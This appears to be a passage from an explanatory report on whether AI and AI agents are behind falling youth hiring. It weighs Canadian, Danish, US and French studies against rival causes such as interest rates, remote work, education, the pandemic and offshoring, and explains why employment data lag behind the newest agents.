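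A Statistics Canada study of November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, MoneySense reports. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study from the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that labour-market weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the kind of office work that AI is good at, so this points to other causes.

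The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have found it increasingly hard to get work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while the rates at which people leave or lose their jobs have stayed about equal. The Logic reports that the gap between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The Bank's researchers caution that AI alone may not have caused this. Because their comparison starts before the pandemic, some of the change could predate ChatGPT.

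In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, then linked each person's answers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, too little to change many jobs. The surveys took place before most firms had access to a useful agent.

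Executives report similarly small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about their own firms. More than 80 per cent reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

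These results are compatible with a large gap among young workers. Those aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, so a firm could employ a tenth fewer of them and lose less than 1 per cent of its staff. An executive might not notice that, or might not connect it with AI.

### Rival explanations

Critics of the Stanford study soon proposed other causes. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion and stop recruiting, and hiring in occupations exposed to AI may depend more on expansion than hiring elsewhere does. US job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. A hiring freeze takes time to reduce employment, so the fall in employment after November 2022 could be a delayed result of an earlier freeze.

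Remote work may also make firms less willing to hire beginners, who need training and supervision. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, call it premature to conclude that AI is replacing junior workers, because the occupations exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for each occupation's characteristics. The table shows how much more slowly the number of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

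| Adjusted for | Difference in growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Working from home explains a little of it, and education explains about half. After adjusting for all three, the data are consistent with no gap.

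The education result has two possible explanations. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed occupations employ many of them. Or AI may have weakened that demand, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

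The pandemic complicates every comparison with 2022. Exposed occupations did relatively well during the lockdowns, when office workers could work from home while shops and restaurants closed, so a later decline could be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative position of exposed occupations was already back to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the fall since then has taken it below normal. They also checked whether technology companies that hired too many people in 2021 were driving the result. The gap remained when they excluded those companies and when they separately excluded all computer occupations.

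Offshoring is harder to rule out, because work that people can do at home on a computer can also move to another country, and AI can do much of it. If a firm moves its customer service abroad, its US payroll shrinks just as it would if AI had replaced the staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their findings broadly hold when they consider outsourcing, and the adjustment for remote work should also cover some of the jobs that could move abroad.

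The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap, which is smaller in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that were ADP clients throughout the period. It therefore leaves out new companies, which might hire young people or use agents instead.

Other researchers rule out some other causes by comparing firms. Borri and colleagues compared firms in the same industry at the same time and, in one version, their job postings for the same occupation. A rise in interest rates that affects all these firms equally can't explain a difference between them, though a slump at the firms more exposed to AI could. Bergeaud and colleagues compared firms that use AI intensively with those that don't. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, which would hide job losses. The comparison can also miss job losses at competitors that never adopted AI.

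A weak economy and AI can both reduce hiring at the same time. A Swedish study described in Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) linked the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to the economy. But it also found that young people had more trouble getting jobs in fields related to AI, while employment among older workers rose.

### When companies blame AI for layoffs

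Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, but nobody has checked whether agents now do that work. A company looks better if it blames AI for job cuts than if it says it hired too many people or lost customers. The French Treasury writes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. It also notes that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries, so some of the companies' statements may well be true.

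Employers may also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, such as avoiding bad publicity or a dispute with their staff, so the counts can be too low as well as too high.

Layoff counts also miss most of what the other studies found, because a firm that stops recruiting junior clerks doesn't announce a layoff. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo concludes that adjustment to AI has happened mainly through hiring "rather than through the displacement of existing workers". But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California, so dismissals may play a part in some places.

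Gizmodo reports that the global chairman of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, cited AI in explaining why it dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people. This statement is no better evidence than a layoff announcement, since PwC sells advice on AI and has a reason to appear ahead in using it.

### Why the data lag behind the agents

Almost all of these data predate the strongest agents. The French figures end in March 2026, the ADP records in June and the job postings in July. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. It solved more than three times as many workdays on *CoworkerBench* as GPT-5.5, which came out in April. No study has employment data from a month when firms could use an agent that good.

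Firms also need time to deploy agents. About two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions, according to a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais. The firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. A firm that has bought chatbots for its support staff already uses AI, but it may be years away from letting an agent run the payroll.

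Once a firm relies on an agent, hiring changes before headcount. Suppose a payroll department has 100 staff, of whom 15 leave each year and are replaced. If an agent lets the department hire only 12 people one year, its hiring falls by 20 per cent but its headcount by only 3 per cent. If the department would otherwise have kept 12 staff under 26, and the three people it didn't hire would have been among them, that age group shrinks by a quarter.

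Any cut in hiring reduces the number of young workers first, including one caused by a recession, higher interest rates or moving jobs abroad. A fall in young workers' employment is therefore an early sign that firms are recruiting less, but it doesn't by itself show that agents are the cause. It also doesn't confirm that test scores predict automation, especially since most of the Stanford gap opened when agents still scored very low on paid projects.

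The small effects on total employment don't show that the tests fail to predict automation, either. The data published so far end before firms could have bought the agents of late 2026, reorganized the work and waited for people to leave, so the data would look much the same even if those agents could do half of a payroll clerk's work.

Employment can also fall before agents can do the work, for example if managers stop recruiting in 2026 because they expect agents to be ready in 2028. Borri and colleagues' results could partly reflect this, since postings at exposed firms fell within months of a release whose direct use was mostly in programming. In that case, the firms might have to start recruiting again if agents turned out worse than managers expected.
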